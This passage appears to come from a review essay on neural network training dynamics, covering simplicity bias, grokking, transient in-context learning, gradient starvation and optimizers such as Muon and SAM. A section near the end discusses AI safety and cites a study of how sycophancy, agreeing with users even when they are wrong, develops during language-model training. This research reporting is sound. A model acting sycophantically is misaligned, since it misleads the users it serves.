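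The loss on the simpler versions levelled off instead of rising as it had in Belrose and colleagues' tests. The rewriting started from real passages and may have left some of their higher-order structure in place, which could explain the difference. Rende and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out leftover correlations, though longer rewriting gave similar results.

They also trained the simplified transformer on artificial sequences with interactions among four tokens. The loss plateaued first at the level of the best two-token approximation, then at that of the best three-token one. The last layer's weights changed first, then the middle layer's, then the first layer's. The last layer could start learning alone because connections that skip the earlier layers gave it direct access to the tokens. The model learned simpler functions before more complex ones, but its layers learned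 in the opposite order from boosting over depth, where the first block learns first.

### An implicit curriculum of skills

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested whether skills also emerge in a fixed order. They created 53 simple tasks, such as copying a word or naming a country's capital, and 38 composite tasks that chain simple ones, such as converting a verb to its "-ing" form and then to capital letters. They tested nine models from four families, with 410 million to 13 billion parameters, at about 20 points in the first trillion tokens of training. They counted a skill as having emerged when a model's accuracy on the task first passed a fixed threshold.

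The models learned copying first, then simple operations on words, extracting facts from a passage, logic and basic world knowledge, and finally multistep arithmetic and harder reasoning. The rank correlation between the orders in which two models learned the tasks averaged 0.81 and ranged from 0.64 to 0.93. (Liu and colleagues report 45 pairs of models, although nine models form only 36.) The models usually learned composite tasks after their components. Liu and colleagues also used tasks with similar internal representations to predict how accuracy on a composite task would change during training. These predictions explained 68% to 84% of the variance on average, depending on the model.

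This evidence is weaker than it looks. The order was consistent when emergence meant reaching a fixed threshold, but not when it meant reaching a certain fraction of a model's own best score. Hard tasks reach a fixed threshold late whatever the path of learning, and tasks that never reached it all tied for last place, which can raise the correlation. Composite tasks also come late because errors compound. If a model gets each of two steps right 80% of the time, and the errors are independent, it gets both right only 64% of the time. A composite task would then pass an 80% threshold after its components even if learning them did nothing to help the model learn to combine them.

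The study also covers a different period of training from the work on n-grams. Pythia processes about 2 million tokens per step, so its unigram and bigram minima came within the first 600 million or so tokens, far too early for checkpoints spread over a trillion tokens to capture. The two results may describe early and late parts of one progression, but no one has shown that the same bias produces both.

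### Statistics and functions

Distributional simplicity bias concerns the information a network uses to learn a function, whereas the claim of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks begin with an essentially linear classifier concerns the function itself. The two ideas are easy to confuse, but neither implies the other.

The single neuron on the rectangles never learns a more complex function, because its boundary is always a straight line. But the direction of that line comes to depend on averages, then covariances, then fourth-order statistics, so a linear phase doesn't show that a network ignores higher-order statistics. Covariances alone can also require a nonlinear classifier. When the label is $x_1x_2$, a linear classifier gets at most three of the four input combinations right, while a quadratic function of the inputs gets all four right. A match between real images and Gaussian copies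 therefore doesn't show that the network is linear.

Refinetti and colleagues discuss one possible link, which is that almost any network is approximately linear in its parameters near its starting weights. For the single neuron, each further term in an expansion around those weights brings in further statistics. But in networks whose kernel changes substantially, the linear approximation fails early in training, while the match with the more realistic copies lasts much longer.

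The neuron passes through the stages of distributional simplicity bias while every correction remains linear. The boosting hypothesis's growth claim requires later corrections to come from richer classes of function, so finding the same stages in a large network is evidence for the claim only if the functions also become more complex.

*Position*, a 2026 paper arguing for the study of training dynamics, gives the example of OpenFold, a network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. OpenFold seems to learn one spatial dimension after another, and its early predictions are close to the best flattened versions of its final ones. This looks like a simplicity bias, but it isn't clear which kind.

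### Simple or merely frequent?

The frequency objection from *Position* applies to this whole account. If networks learn some patterns earlier only because they are common, and simple patterns happen to be common, then "simple first" reflects the world, or how people collect data, rather than a bias in training. The quantization hypothesis, which Liu and colleagues discuss, also suggests that frequency matters. It holds that language models acquire separate skills in the order that best reduces the total loss, which would put frequently useful skills first.

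In text, an n-gram's frequency is closely connected to its order. Every occurrence of "the cat" is also an occurrence of "cat", so a phrase can never be more common than the words in it. The n-gram stages fit both explanations, as does *Position*'s evidence of a subnetwork that predicts bigrams early in training.

Frequency can't be the whole explanation, however. In the hard target of Abbe and colleagues, the product of four inputs gives the answer in every example, yet SGD needs far more steps to learn it than to learn a single input that is equally reliable. The data alone don't determine what a network learns either, since Dragutinović and colleagues made the same network favour different features of identical images by changing the optimizer.

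Natural text offers a way to separate the effects of frequency and simplicity. A common phrase such as "at the end of the" occurs far more often than a rare word such as "ostrich". If frequency determines what is learned first, a model should learn to complete the phrase before it learns how rare the word is. If the simplicity of the statistic matters more, it should learn the word's frequency first. Michaelov and colleagues' correlations pool common and rare words, so they do not settle the question, but analyzing the two separately in the same checkpoints could.

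## Whether early functions are kept, replaced or block later ones

The order in which a network learns functions does not show what happens to the early ones later in training. Gradient boosting adds each new function to a sum and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. If ordinary training resembles boosting, the finished network should still contain the functions it learned early.

### Two meanings of "kept"

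A network keeps an early function in its predictions if it still gets right what the simple classifier got right, and it keeps the mechanism if the same weights still carry out the same computation. Either can happen without the other. For example, an early computation could survive intact while later parts of the network override its result.

The retention plateau in the 2019 experiments concerns only the network's predictions. It is weaker support for the boosting analogy than it seems, because boosting guarantees only that earlier mechanisms survive. Testing the analogy properly requires examining the mechanisms inside the network.

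### Bigram predictions inside trained language models

Michaelov and colleagues, among others, found that language models' outputs come close to bigram frequencies early in training and then move away. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, asked whether the models still contain the bigram function afterwards.

They froze all the weights of a trained model and multiplied each one, except the embeddings, by an adjustable number between 0 and 1. They then trained only these numbers to make the model's output match bigram probabilities, with a penalty that pushed the numbers towards zero. By the end nearly every number was close to 0 or 1, which left only a small subset of the original weights switched on.

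In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, the subset contained 1.4 million of 805 million weights, or 0.17%. Chang and Bergen compared its predictions with those of a true bigram model using surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual next token. The subset's surprisals correlated at 0.959 with the bigram model's, compared with 0.632 for the full network. Across model sizes, the correlation stopped improving at about 10 million active weights.

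Switching off the bigram weights in the full model raised its loss drastically, and the text it generated repeated one frequent token. Switching off a random set of the same size, spread over the layers in the same way, had almost no effect. Chang and Bergen also searched for the small subset of weights that best imitates the full model. This subset was larger than the bigram subset and contained 38% of its weights, but switching it off did about as much damage.

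Chang and Bergen repeated the search on checkpoints from throughout training. Bigram subnetworks existed long after the full model's output had moved away from bigrams. They matched bigram predictions best around step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model's output had been closest to those predictions. After that, a subnetwork needed more weights to match them equally well. With 500,000 weights, it could reach a correlation of 0.949 at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. Chang and Bergen suggest that later training partly repurposed the weights for subtler predictions.

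This looks like the kind of retention that boosting has, because the mechanism survives even though the predictions have changed. But the search can find a bigram subnetwork even when all the weights outside the embeddings are random. When Chang and Bergen randomized those weights in the 1-billion-parameter model and dropped the penalty, they still found a subnetwork with a correlation of 0.986, compared with 0.987 for the trained model. The embeddings hold much of the bigram information, so the existence of a subnetwork proves little about the other weights.

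The removal experiment is better evidence because it shows that the finished model depends on these particular weights, though not that they have the same function as at step 4,000. The search also started afresh at each checkpoint, so it could have picked different weights each time. The safest conclusion is that the model keeps its ability to make bigram predictions, but later training partly changes how it makes them.

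An early mechanism can also persist without being useful. *Position* gives the example of neurons in image networks that respond to a single class. Researchers once hoped these neurons would explain how networks work, but the neurons turned out to harm performance, and a 2023 study found that they were left over from early training.

### Grokking: an early solution that disappears

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) observed a network discard its first solution. They trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113, on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon fitted all the training pairs but failed on the rest. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a delayed improvement called grokking.

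Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm that the finished network used. It represents each number as an angle on a circle, adds the angles, and gives every possible answer $c$ a score built from terms of the form

$$\cos\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}(a+b-c)\right)$$

Each term is largest when $c$ is the correct answer. The network used five values of $k$. Removing the terms for those five values from its output reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it.

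This let Nanda and colleagues track the algorithm before it visibly affected test accuracy. At each stage of training, they measured the loss with only the five waves kept, and the training loss with only those five removed. If the network is relying on memorization, removing the five waves should hardly change the training loss.

| Phase | Epochs | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | Training loss falls, and the network does not use the five waves |
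| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Training and test loss stay flat, but the answers on training pairs depend more and more on the five waves |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | The memorized solution disappears, and test loss drops suddenly |

The mechanism behind the predictions changed completely between the first phase and the last, but the predictions on the training pairs were correct throughout. A measure based on those predictions would therefore show perfect retention despite the change.

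Weight decay caused the change by favouring the solution that needs smaller weights. The residual cannot explain it, because the training loss was already close to zero when the new algorithm began to grow, leaving boosting almost nothing to fit. Suppose a memorizing circuit needs squared weights totalling 6 to produce the full correct output, a general circuit needs only 2, and each circuit's total is proportional to its share of the output. Every split fits the training data equally well, but an even split has a combined total of 4, and moving the whole output to the general circuit reduces that to 2.

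The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a theory by Varma and colleagues, which predicted that a network could lose its general solution after learning it ("ungrokking"). Experiments confirmed this prediction. Ungrokking can happen if training continues on a much smaller dataset, because the network needs only small weights to memorize a few examples.

Nanda and colleagues' networks grokked only with weight decay or another form of regularization, and the 2019 experiments used none. The two results are therefore compatible, but grokking shows that the plateau may not carry over to networks trained with weight decay, as most modern ones are. Grokking is also an imperfect test of what happens to simple early functions, because the solution that disappears is a memorized table and the one that replaces it is more compact.

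### In-context learning that fades

A general strategy can also disappear. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied in-context learning, the ability to learn a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. They gave a 12-layer transformer eight labeled images of handwritten characters and trained it to label a ninth. Three of the eight always showed the same character as the ninth, so the network could find a match and copy its label. Each character also had the same label throughout training, so the network could instead memorize the labels.

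To test for copying, Singh and colleagues relabelled the characters at random as 0 or 1, which made memorized labels useless. Accuracy on this test rose well above the 50% expected by chance, peaked, and then declined, while the training loss fell throughout. Most runs lasted 50 million steps. An earlier study with the same settings stopped at 500,000, before the peak, and so saw no decline. A plateau in a short experiment is therefore weak evidence that a function is permanent, because the function may not have had time to fade.

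Here a penalty on large weights did the opposite of what it does in grokking. It preserved the early strategy for as long as the experiments ran, and the memorized labels faded instead. The penalty worked when Singh and colleagues applied it only to the image encoder or only to the transformer's fully connected layers, where earlier research had located memorized information. Applying it only to the attention layers did not help. This suggests that copying fades because it competes with memorization.

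Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, reproduced the effect in a transformer with two attention layers. They found that in the late strategy, the network recalled which label belonged to the query image, but could use that memory only if the label also appeared somewhere in the input. To test which strategy the network was using, they swapped the two labels in the input. A network that copies from the matching image gives the swapped label, while one that relies on memory gives the original. The strategies coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences, as the memory-based one gradually became dominant.

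Copying needs both layers. Heads in the first layer attach information about each image to the label that follows it, and heads in the second layer find the label whose image matches the query and copy it to the output. As the strategy changed, the first-layer heads switched from attending to the preceding image to attending to their own position. The second layer hardly changed. When Singh and colleagues transplanted its final weights into earlier checkpoints, the network behaved as it originally had at each checkpoint after the initial plateau. Freezing the first layer at any checkpoint kept the behaviour fixed from then on.

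So the network replaced half of its early mechanism and reused the other half. Nothing like this happens in boosting, because its learners don't share parts.

The sharing also helps to explain why copying appears. On data that only copying could solve, a new network got stuck on a long plateau, but it learned quickly when given the second-layer weights from a finished network. Those weights might have carried traces of earlier copying, so the researchers repeated the test with weights from a network trained on data that copying could not solve. These weights also helped, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. When a network mastered the memory-based strategy before training on the ordinary data, copying never appeared. The memory-based strategy can therefore help copying form or prevent it, depending on how far that strategy has developed.

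Singh and colleagues condensed this into a small model, with the loss

$$\left(\lVert a^*b^*c^* - abc\rVert^2 + \mu\right)\,\lVert d^*b^*c^* - dbc\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\lVert ad\rVert^2$$

Each letter stands for a list of numbers, the stars mark the correct values, and the products multiply every combination of entries. Copying needs $a$, $b$ and $c$, while the memory-based strategy needs $d$, $b$ and $c$. The last term penalizes having both $a$ and $d$, which mimics how the first layer has to serve one strategy or the other. $d$ takes longest to learn because it is the longest list. The constant $\mu$ is the loss that remains even if copying is perfect. In simulations with $\mu = 0.1$, $a$ almost reached its correct value and then shrank back to zero, whereas copying persisted when $\mu$ was 0.

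This led to the prediction that copying would persist in real transformers if the match were exact. Copying probably leaves some loss because two drawings of the same character differ. When Singh and colleagues put the query image itself among the labelled examples, copying persisted in both the two-layer and the 12-layer network. So an early function is at risk of being replaced if it leaves an error that a competing function can remove.

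Something similar may happen in language models. *Position* cites evidence that, as these models store tasks in their weights, they rely less on induction heads, the second-layer heads in the copying mechanism.

### How an easy feature starves the others

If an early function leaves almost no error, the opposite can happen, and the network may never learn anything else. Suppose two features both predict the label $y$ perfectly, but the first is three times as large:

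$$x_1 = 3y, \qquad x_2 = y, \qquad F = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$$

Each gradient step changes a weight in proportion to the residual times the feature. Since $x_1$ is three times as large as $x_2$, $w_1$ grows three times as fast as $w_2$ when both start at zero. Each weight is then multiplied by its feature, so $x_1$ supplies 90% of the score. Without $x_1$, $x_2$ would have supplied all of it. If $x_1$ points the wrong way on new data, the network gets every example wrong, even though $x_2$ still points the right way.

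The 2018 paper *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* named this effect gradient starvation and described a version in which frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki and colleagues (2020) studied it for the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is the logistic loss. With this loss, examples that already have confident, correct scores barely affect the weights. Once an easy feature has given most examples such scores, little gradient remains for learning other features.

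They proved a limited version of this for a network with a fixed tangent kernel, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. Under some approximations, when two features of unequal strength are slightly coupled, strengthening the stronger one reduces the network's final response to the weaker one. The fixed-kernel account, in which components are learned independently, therefore depends on the squared loss. With cross-entropy, removing an easy component can help a network learn harder ones even if the kernel never changes, which is the opposite of what happens with staircase targets.

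In one demonstration, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network with 500 hidden neurons to separate two interlocking crescents of points. The network learned a curved boundary when no straight line could separate the classes. After they moved the crescents just far enough apart for a line to fit between them, the network used only the horizontal coordinate. Longer training, weight decay and a different optimizer did not change this.

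In an image experiment, a network was trained to distinguish the digits 0–4 from 5–9 after the digits were coloured red or green. Colour agreed with the label 80% to 90% of the time in training but 10% of the time in testing. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a classifier that used only shape could reach at most 75% accuracy. With ordinary training, the network's accuracy was 91.1% on the training data and 23.7% on the test data.

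Pezeshki and colleagues then replaced weight decay with a penalty on the size of the network's outputs, which stops the easy feature from producing very confident scores. Test accuracy rose to 68.4%. The network still used colour. On coloured images with no digit, it was still wrong about 90% of the time, but it was less confident, so shape could outweigh colour when both were present. Both networks kept the easy feature, and the penalty changed whether the network also learned the harder one.

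The result was similar when the network had to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. The penalty raised accuracy on the worst-performing group from 40% to 83%, but lowered average accuracy from 94.6% to 91.6%. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that they used the test data to choose the settings in the digit experiment, so these results show what the penalty can do under favourable conditions.

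### When the simple feature is the worse one

Starvation is easiest to understand when the easy feature is as good as the others, but Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) found in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that networks can keep relying on a simple feature even when better ones are available.

"The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks" uses datasets built from features of known complexity. A single threshold on a linear feature separates the classes. On a five-slab feature, the classes alternate over five ranges, so a classifier needs four thresholds. The paper measures a network's reliance on a feature by shuffling its values among the examples, which breaks its connection to the label. A drop in accuracy to 50% means the network depends on that feature, while no change means the network ignores it.

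When one linear feature and 49 five-slab features all predicted the label perfectly, networks used only the linear one. Networks also used a five-slab feature and ignored seven-slab ones, so the preference isn't specific to linear functions. In a dataset of images with an MNIST digit above a CIFAR-10 photograph of a car or truck, shuffling the digits reduced the network's performance to chance, while shuffling the photographs had no effect.

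In one experiment, Shah and colleagues made the linear feature unreliable for a tenth of the examples, so that it could be right at most 95% of the time. The five-slab features still predicted the labels perfectly, and SGD learns them quickly when they are the only features available. The networks nevertheless relied exclusively on the linear feature. Quintin points out that the networks memorized the examples the linear feature got wrong, and reports no grokking after 2.5 million further steps with weight decay. A more efficient general solution therefore does not always replace a memorized one, at least not within that time.

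Gradient starvation alone can't account for this result. The misclassified examples keep large residuals, so there is still plenty of gradient for learning a better feature. But in 50 dimensions, the network can probably reduce those residuals more easily by memorizing a few scattered points than by coordinating several neurons to form a slab pattern. After that, learning the slabs would do little to reduce the training loss.

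These datasets are artificial. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) note in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that early demonstrations used semi-synthetic data because no general definition of a "feature" existed. In ordinary photographs, nobody can list all the features a network might have used instead.

### Would boosting do the same?

If the simple feature fits the target perfectly, boosting also uses no others. A full step on that feature leaves no residual, and with smaller steps, the same feature still fits the residuals perfectly in every round.

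The answer changes when the simple feature is right only 95% of the time. With the logistic loss, the best first step gives each example a score of magnitude 1.47. The residual then has magnitude 0.1 on the examples that the simple classifier gets right and 1.9 on those it gets wrong. Averaged over all the examples, the product of the residual with each classifier's answer (+1 or −1) is:

- simple classifier: $0.95 \times 0.1 - 0.05 \times 1.9 = 0$
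- perfect classifier: $0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 1.9 = 0.19$

The simple classifier is now useless to boosting, and the perfect one is the best possible choice for the next round, provided that the class of weak learners contains it. Small trees could also build a slab pattern one threshold at a time. (Shah and colleagues rotated their data at random, which would make this much harder for trees that test one input at a time.)

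A network in the same position has the same residuals, but SGD takes a small step from the current weights instead of searching a whole class of learners. For this reason, the unreliable-feature experiment counts against the boosting analogy. The network keeps the early, simple feature, as boosting would, but does not add the component that boosting would choose next.

### Behaviour instilled early in training

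These results matter for AI safety because people can supervise a model more easily while it is still weak. Quintin argued in 2022 that gradient starvation could help behaviour instilled at that stage persist. Once a behaviour produces good answers on the training examples, those examples generate little gradient to change it or to build an alternative. A developer's early choices could then have a large effect on the final model.

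Starvation protects a behaviour only while it continues to fit the training data. If later data contradict it, the residuals become large again and training can change the behaviour. Singh and colleagues' experiments show that even a behaviour that fits the data well may fade if another strategy fits slightly better.

The image experiments do not establish the argument. Shah and colleagues and Pezeshki and colleagues included both the easy and hard features throughout training, and their main tests measured which of them the finished network used. Neither group taught the network something first and then checked whether it survived a change in the data. Colour and stroke shape are also very different from behaviour such as honesty.

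Recent studies of language models test this more directly, but their findings differ. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines sentences that mention two people, one of them twice, where the correct next word is the name that appeared once. Early in training, models favour the repeated name, but mature Pythia models overcome this tendency. Two other models, trained on ordinary web text for 200,000 and 105,000 steps, developed the same early error but never a strong preference for the correct name. In Pythia, training may have added a component that cancels the copying, as a later learner in boosting corrects earlier errors, or it may have altered the copying itself.

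Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, seems to form late. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) measures how vulnerable a model is to different kinds of pressure at successive checkpoints. In OLMo-3 7B, the pattern of vulnerabilities had a correlation of at most 0.15 with the pattern at the end of pretraining throughout the first two stages. The correlation rose mainly in the third stage, reaching 0.65. Neighbouring checkpoints late in the second stage had similar patterns, so an earlier pattern was stable for a while and then mostly disappeared.

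*Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models* (2026) finds that early data has a lasting effect. Models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters learned English less well if they had first trained on another kind of data. The effect appeared in models that were small relative to the amount of data, which suggests that limited capacity is the cause. Starvation, by contrast, can block a feature even when the network has ample room to learn it.

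Research on memorized text suggests that what models learn early tends not to persist. *Position* cites findings that models gradually forget early data unless they see it again, and that later data has more influence. It also cites evidence that social biases from pretraining survive fine-tuning, but models could have learned those biases late in pretraining.

*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) tries to separate a model's behavior from the training that produced it. It compares checkpoints that, after a first round of fine-tuning, perform equally well on following instructions, refusing harmful requests and general capability. The same further training still changed them in different ways, so their earlier training had left differences that ordinary tests missed. The paper attributes these differences to the last data seen in pretraining, not the first.

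## Whether the order comes from the network, the optimizer or the data

In gradient boosting, a person chooses the class of weak learners before training starts. No one does this for an ordinary network, but the implicit boosting hypothesis requires a stable sequence of function classes, each richer than the last. This sequence could come from the network's architecture, the optimizer or the data. Researchers have varied each of these and found that all three affect which functions a network learns.

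### Networks that prefer complex functions

*Neural Redshift*, the 2024 study of networks with random weights, examined which components make a network's functions simple. Complexity was lower with ReLU activations, the residual connections used in ResNets, and layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard average and spread. Large weights and multiplication of internal signals raised complexity, while width made no difference. Teney and colleagues also found that a network's complexity at random weights correlated strongly with its complexity after training.

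They then built a network with no preference for low frequencies, whose parameters are the sizes and offsets of sine waves of every frequency. Gradient descent can train this network, but they found the network "practically useless". This fits the fixed-kernel account. If every wave has its own parameters and all are equally easy to change, no wave has a larger eigenvalue than the others, so none is learned first. Gradient descent therefore doesn't favour simple functions in every network.

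Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function from data. In each round, they trained a network from new random weights with a fixed activation function, then adjusted the function to reduce the error on held-out examples. They measured complexity as the total distance the output moves up and down along a straight path between two training examples. For example, an output that rises from 0 to 1 scores 1, while one that rises to 1, falls back to 0 and rises to 1 again scores 3.

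On four standard image datasets, the learned activations barely improved on ReLU. When the search began from ReLU, it ended at a smooth variant very similar to GeLU, which many networks already use. The learned activations clearly helped when the networks had to output the class as a number, such as 7 for a picture of a 7. ReLU networks were less accurate at this task, and more complex functions were more accurate. In ordinary classification, complexity and accuracy were not clearly related. Whether simple or complex functions work better on the same images can therefore depend on how the labels are coded.

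Ordinary networks also generally did worse than decision trees on 16 tabular datasets. Learned activation functions closed the gap, and a separate learned function for each input column sometimes put the network ahead. This suggests that choosing an activation function is like choosing a weak learner in boosting, since each choice suits some data better than others.

No single nonlinear function seems to suit every task. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) replaced the nonlinear functions in small transformers with curves optimized for one task, then trained new models with those curves on other tasks. On addition and on nested modular arithmetic, the optimized models learned two to three times as fast as standard ones. But the benefits rarely carried over to other algorithmic tasks, except between closely related ones such as ordinary addition and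 addition with the digits reversed. Many of the specialized models did worse than a standard transformer on tasks they were not optimized for.

The differences were much smaller for language. On TinyStories, the best optimized models changed next-token accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 percentage points, depending on model size. The designs transferred well between English and computer code.

These studies mostly compare finished functions, so they don't show what each network learned first. But the boosting hypothesis does need to be stated for a particular architecture, because "progressively richer classes" may mean one sequence for a ReLU network and another for a network whose activation function favours rapid changes.

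### Simplicity without a learning order

A network can also favour simple functions for a reason unrelated to the path of training. Many weight settings compute the same function, and some functions correspond to far more settings than others. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) credits Valle-Pérez and colleagues with showing that this map from parameters to functions is biased towards low-complexity functions.

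A single neuron is enough to see the effect. Let it have two inputs, each +1 or −1, and let it answer with the sign of $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + b$. Draw $w_1$, $w_2$ and $b$ independently from the same normal distribution. There are 16 ways to label the four input combinations, and their probabilities are:

| Type of function | Number of functions | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer for every input | 2 | 10.8% |
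| Copies one input, or its opposite | 4 | 10.8% |
| Singles out one combination, such as "both are +1" | 8 | 4.4% |
| Depends on whether the inputs are equal | 2 | 0% |

If the training data contain only the two combinations with $x_1 = +1$, both labeled +1, four of the functions fit the data. These are "always +1", "copy $x_1$", and two that each single out one combination. Drawing random weights until they fit the data would produce one of the two simpler functions 71% of the time. This procedure uses no gradients and has no order of learning.

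Mingard and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* that real training behaves much like this kind of random draw. They found that the probability of SGD arriving at a given function correlates closely with the probability of drawing that function at random from those that fit the training data. In *Deep Neural Networks Have an Inbuilt Occam's Razor* (2025), Mingard, Rees and colleagues argue that the networks' built-in bias is toward functions with short descriptions.

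The view that training favors simple functions because they occupy most of the weight space concerns where training ends. The linear phase concerns how training gets there, so both accounts can be right. Drawing weights at random favors some functions over others but involves no learning order. When gradient descent fits a straight line, it learns one component before another, but the final line is the best fit whatever the order. A network could start with a linear function because of its tangent kernel and end with a simple nonlinear one because such functions occupy most of the weight space.

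The parameter-to-function view weakens one argument for implicit boosting. If randomly chosen parameters are likely to produce simple functions, good generalization is not evidence that a network built its solution in stages. But the map from parameters to functions doesn't depend on the optimizer, so it can't by itself explain why two optimizers lead the same network to different solutions on the same data.

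### Large and small steps

The learning rate can change the order in which a network learns patterns. In *Towards Explaining the Regularization Effect of Initial Large Learning Rate in Training Neural Networks*, Li, Wei and Ma (2019) added a small, memorizable patch to CIFAR-10 images. With a small learning rate, the network learned the patch almost immediately and came to rely on it too much. With a large initial rate, it ignored the patch until they lowered the rate.

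Nakkiran and colleagues also used small learning rates. The two findings don't conflict, because their tasks contained no such patch and a memorizable pattern can itself be close to linear. But an order observed at small learning rates may not hold at the larger ones common in practice. Changing the learning rate in boosting leaves the class of weak learners the same, whereas in a network it may change which patterns are learned first.

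### Muon learns everything at once

The Muon optimizer provides a sharper test because a simplified form of it removes the order completely. The gradient of a weight matrix is also a matrix, which can be split into separate directions of different strengths. SGD keeps those strengths, while Muon sets them all to approximately 1, so its update is about the same size in every direction.

Dragutinović and colleagues work out the consequence for the two-layer linear network, where each mode of strength $s$ depends on a product of two weights. With exact equalization and starting weights near zero, both weights grow at the same constant rate, and the learned strength is

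$$u(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Modes of strength 4, 2 and 1 finish growing at times 2, 1.41 and 1. All three grow together, and the weakest finishes first, whereas the strongest finishes first under ordinary gradient flow.

In boosting with squared loss, halving the residuals halves the next correction. The simplified Muon instead takes a full-sized step however small the remaining error is, so in simulations the learned strengths kept overshooting and oscillating around their correct values. Muon therefore does not fit the residual claim or the growth claim.

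To see whether this carries over to nonlinear networks, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to each MNIST image, in a position that depended on the digit. A convolutional network could then classify the image by the digit's shape or by the pixel. They tested it on images where the pixel was in the position for a different digit. The network trained with SGD relied on shape alone for much longer than the one trained with Muon. At the end of training, the SGD network still used the shape more often than the pixel, while the Muon network used the pixel more often. With a brighter pixel, the SGD network relied on the pixel instead, and the Muon network was better at recognizing digits.

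Throughout training, a linear classifier applied to the last hidden layer of either network could recover both features. When accuracy on the conflicting images fell, it fell because the pixel had gained influence, while the information about shape was still there. This form of retention doesn't depend on one feature being learned before the other, so it is not specific to boosting.

Learning in order can also help a network find a shared rule. In one task, seven input sources each encoded the numbers 1 to 4 differently, and a linear network had to produce the correct output at one of seven destinations. Training covered 14 of the 49 source-destination pairs. With SGD, the network also gave the right answers for the other 35, whereas with the simplified Muon it fitted the training pairs perfectly but failed on the rest.

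A small transformer showed the same contrast. It was trained to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. With SGD, it could then count in steps of −2, which were not in its training data, almost as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon it did poorly. Introducing the steps gradually did not improve Muon's result. AdamW normally failed too, but it did better when the researchers trained one attention head at a time, although success depended heavily on the learning rate. In this task, the order in which the weights were trained mattered more than the order of the data.

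The transformer result depends on the loss and the architecture. SGD also failed on the unseen step when Dragutinović and colleagues switched to cross-entropy loss, added layer normalization or added fully connected layers, and standard language models use all three. The experiments show that a gradient-based optimizer can remove the simple-to-complex order, but they don't show that SGD would preserve it in a modern transformer.

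### Sharpness-aware minimization

Another optimizer, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), may make a network learn simple and complex functions at more similar speeds, while still learning the simple ones first. At each step, it moves the weights a short distance $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. This discourages solutions where a small change in the weights would sharply increase the loss.

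Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, analyse SAM on a simplified transformer whose attention heads learn the main directions of variation in the input one by one. Let $v$ be the size of a head's weights and $\lambda$ the variance of the inputs along its direction. Early in the learning of each direction, and in suitable units of time,

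$$\text{gradient descent: } \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 \qquad \text{SAM: } \frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2v^2 - \frac{2\rho}{\sqrt{3}}\lambda^2v$$

SAM slows learning along every direction, but by different amounts. Gangavarapu and colleagues prove that it brings the learning times proportionally closer together, which they describe as a lower simplicity bias.

The theorem gives the sign of the effect but not its size, which can be tiny. For example, suppose two directions have $\lambda = 2$ and $\lambda = 1$, both heads start at 0.01, and the early phase ends when they reach about 0.079 and 0.1. Under gradient descent, the stronger direction takes 19.5% of the total time. Under SAM, its share stays below 20% for any $\rho$ the theorem allows, because the factor $\lambda^2$ still makes the stronger direction about four times as fast. But in the paper's simulations, the drops in the loss were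 visibly more even with SAM, and the median test loss over 25 runs was lower.

SAM is too slow for most language models. Fine-tuning a 2.7-billion-parameter model with a version of SAM took more than six times as long as with AdamW. Gangavarapu and colleagues therefore tried to get the same effect by changing the data. They briefly trained a small model on 262,000 mathematics problems and solutions, picked out the roughly 38% of examples on which its loss stayed high, and repeated those examples when fine-tuning larger models. Accuracy on mathematics tests rose by up to 18% in relative terms. Repeating the same number of random examples made little difference, and repeating easy ones lowered accuracy.

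A weaker simplicity bias may not be the cause of these gains. The repetition also helped under Muon, which has no such bias to reduce in the simplified theory. The network may have more left to learn from hard examples. Changing the mix of training examples did affect the result under two very different optimizers.

### When the data offer no first step

Hacohen, Choshen and Weinshall's finding that networks of different architectures learn the same examples first is also evidence for the role of data. If each architecture imposed an order of its own, they should disagree more. The shared order disappeared on some synthetic data, so networks do not impose one on any data whatever. Natural images seem to supply something that these datasets lacked, such as patterns that are both simple and informative. (Such patterns may also be frequent, which is a separate explanation.)

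The smallest dataset without an informative simple pattern is the exclusive-or function, XOR, which returns 1 if exactly one of two bits is 1:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This is the earlier product of two inputs, written in a different notation. Each value of $x_1$ appears once with each label, as does each value of $x_2$, so neither input alone provides any information about the label.

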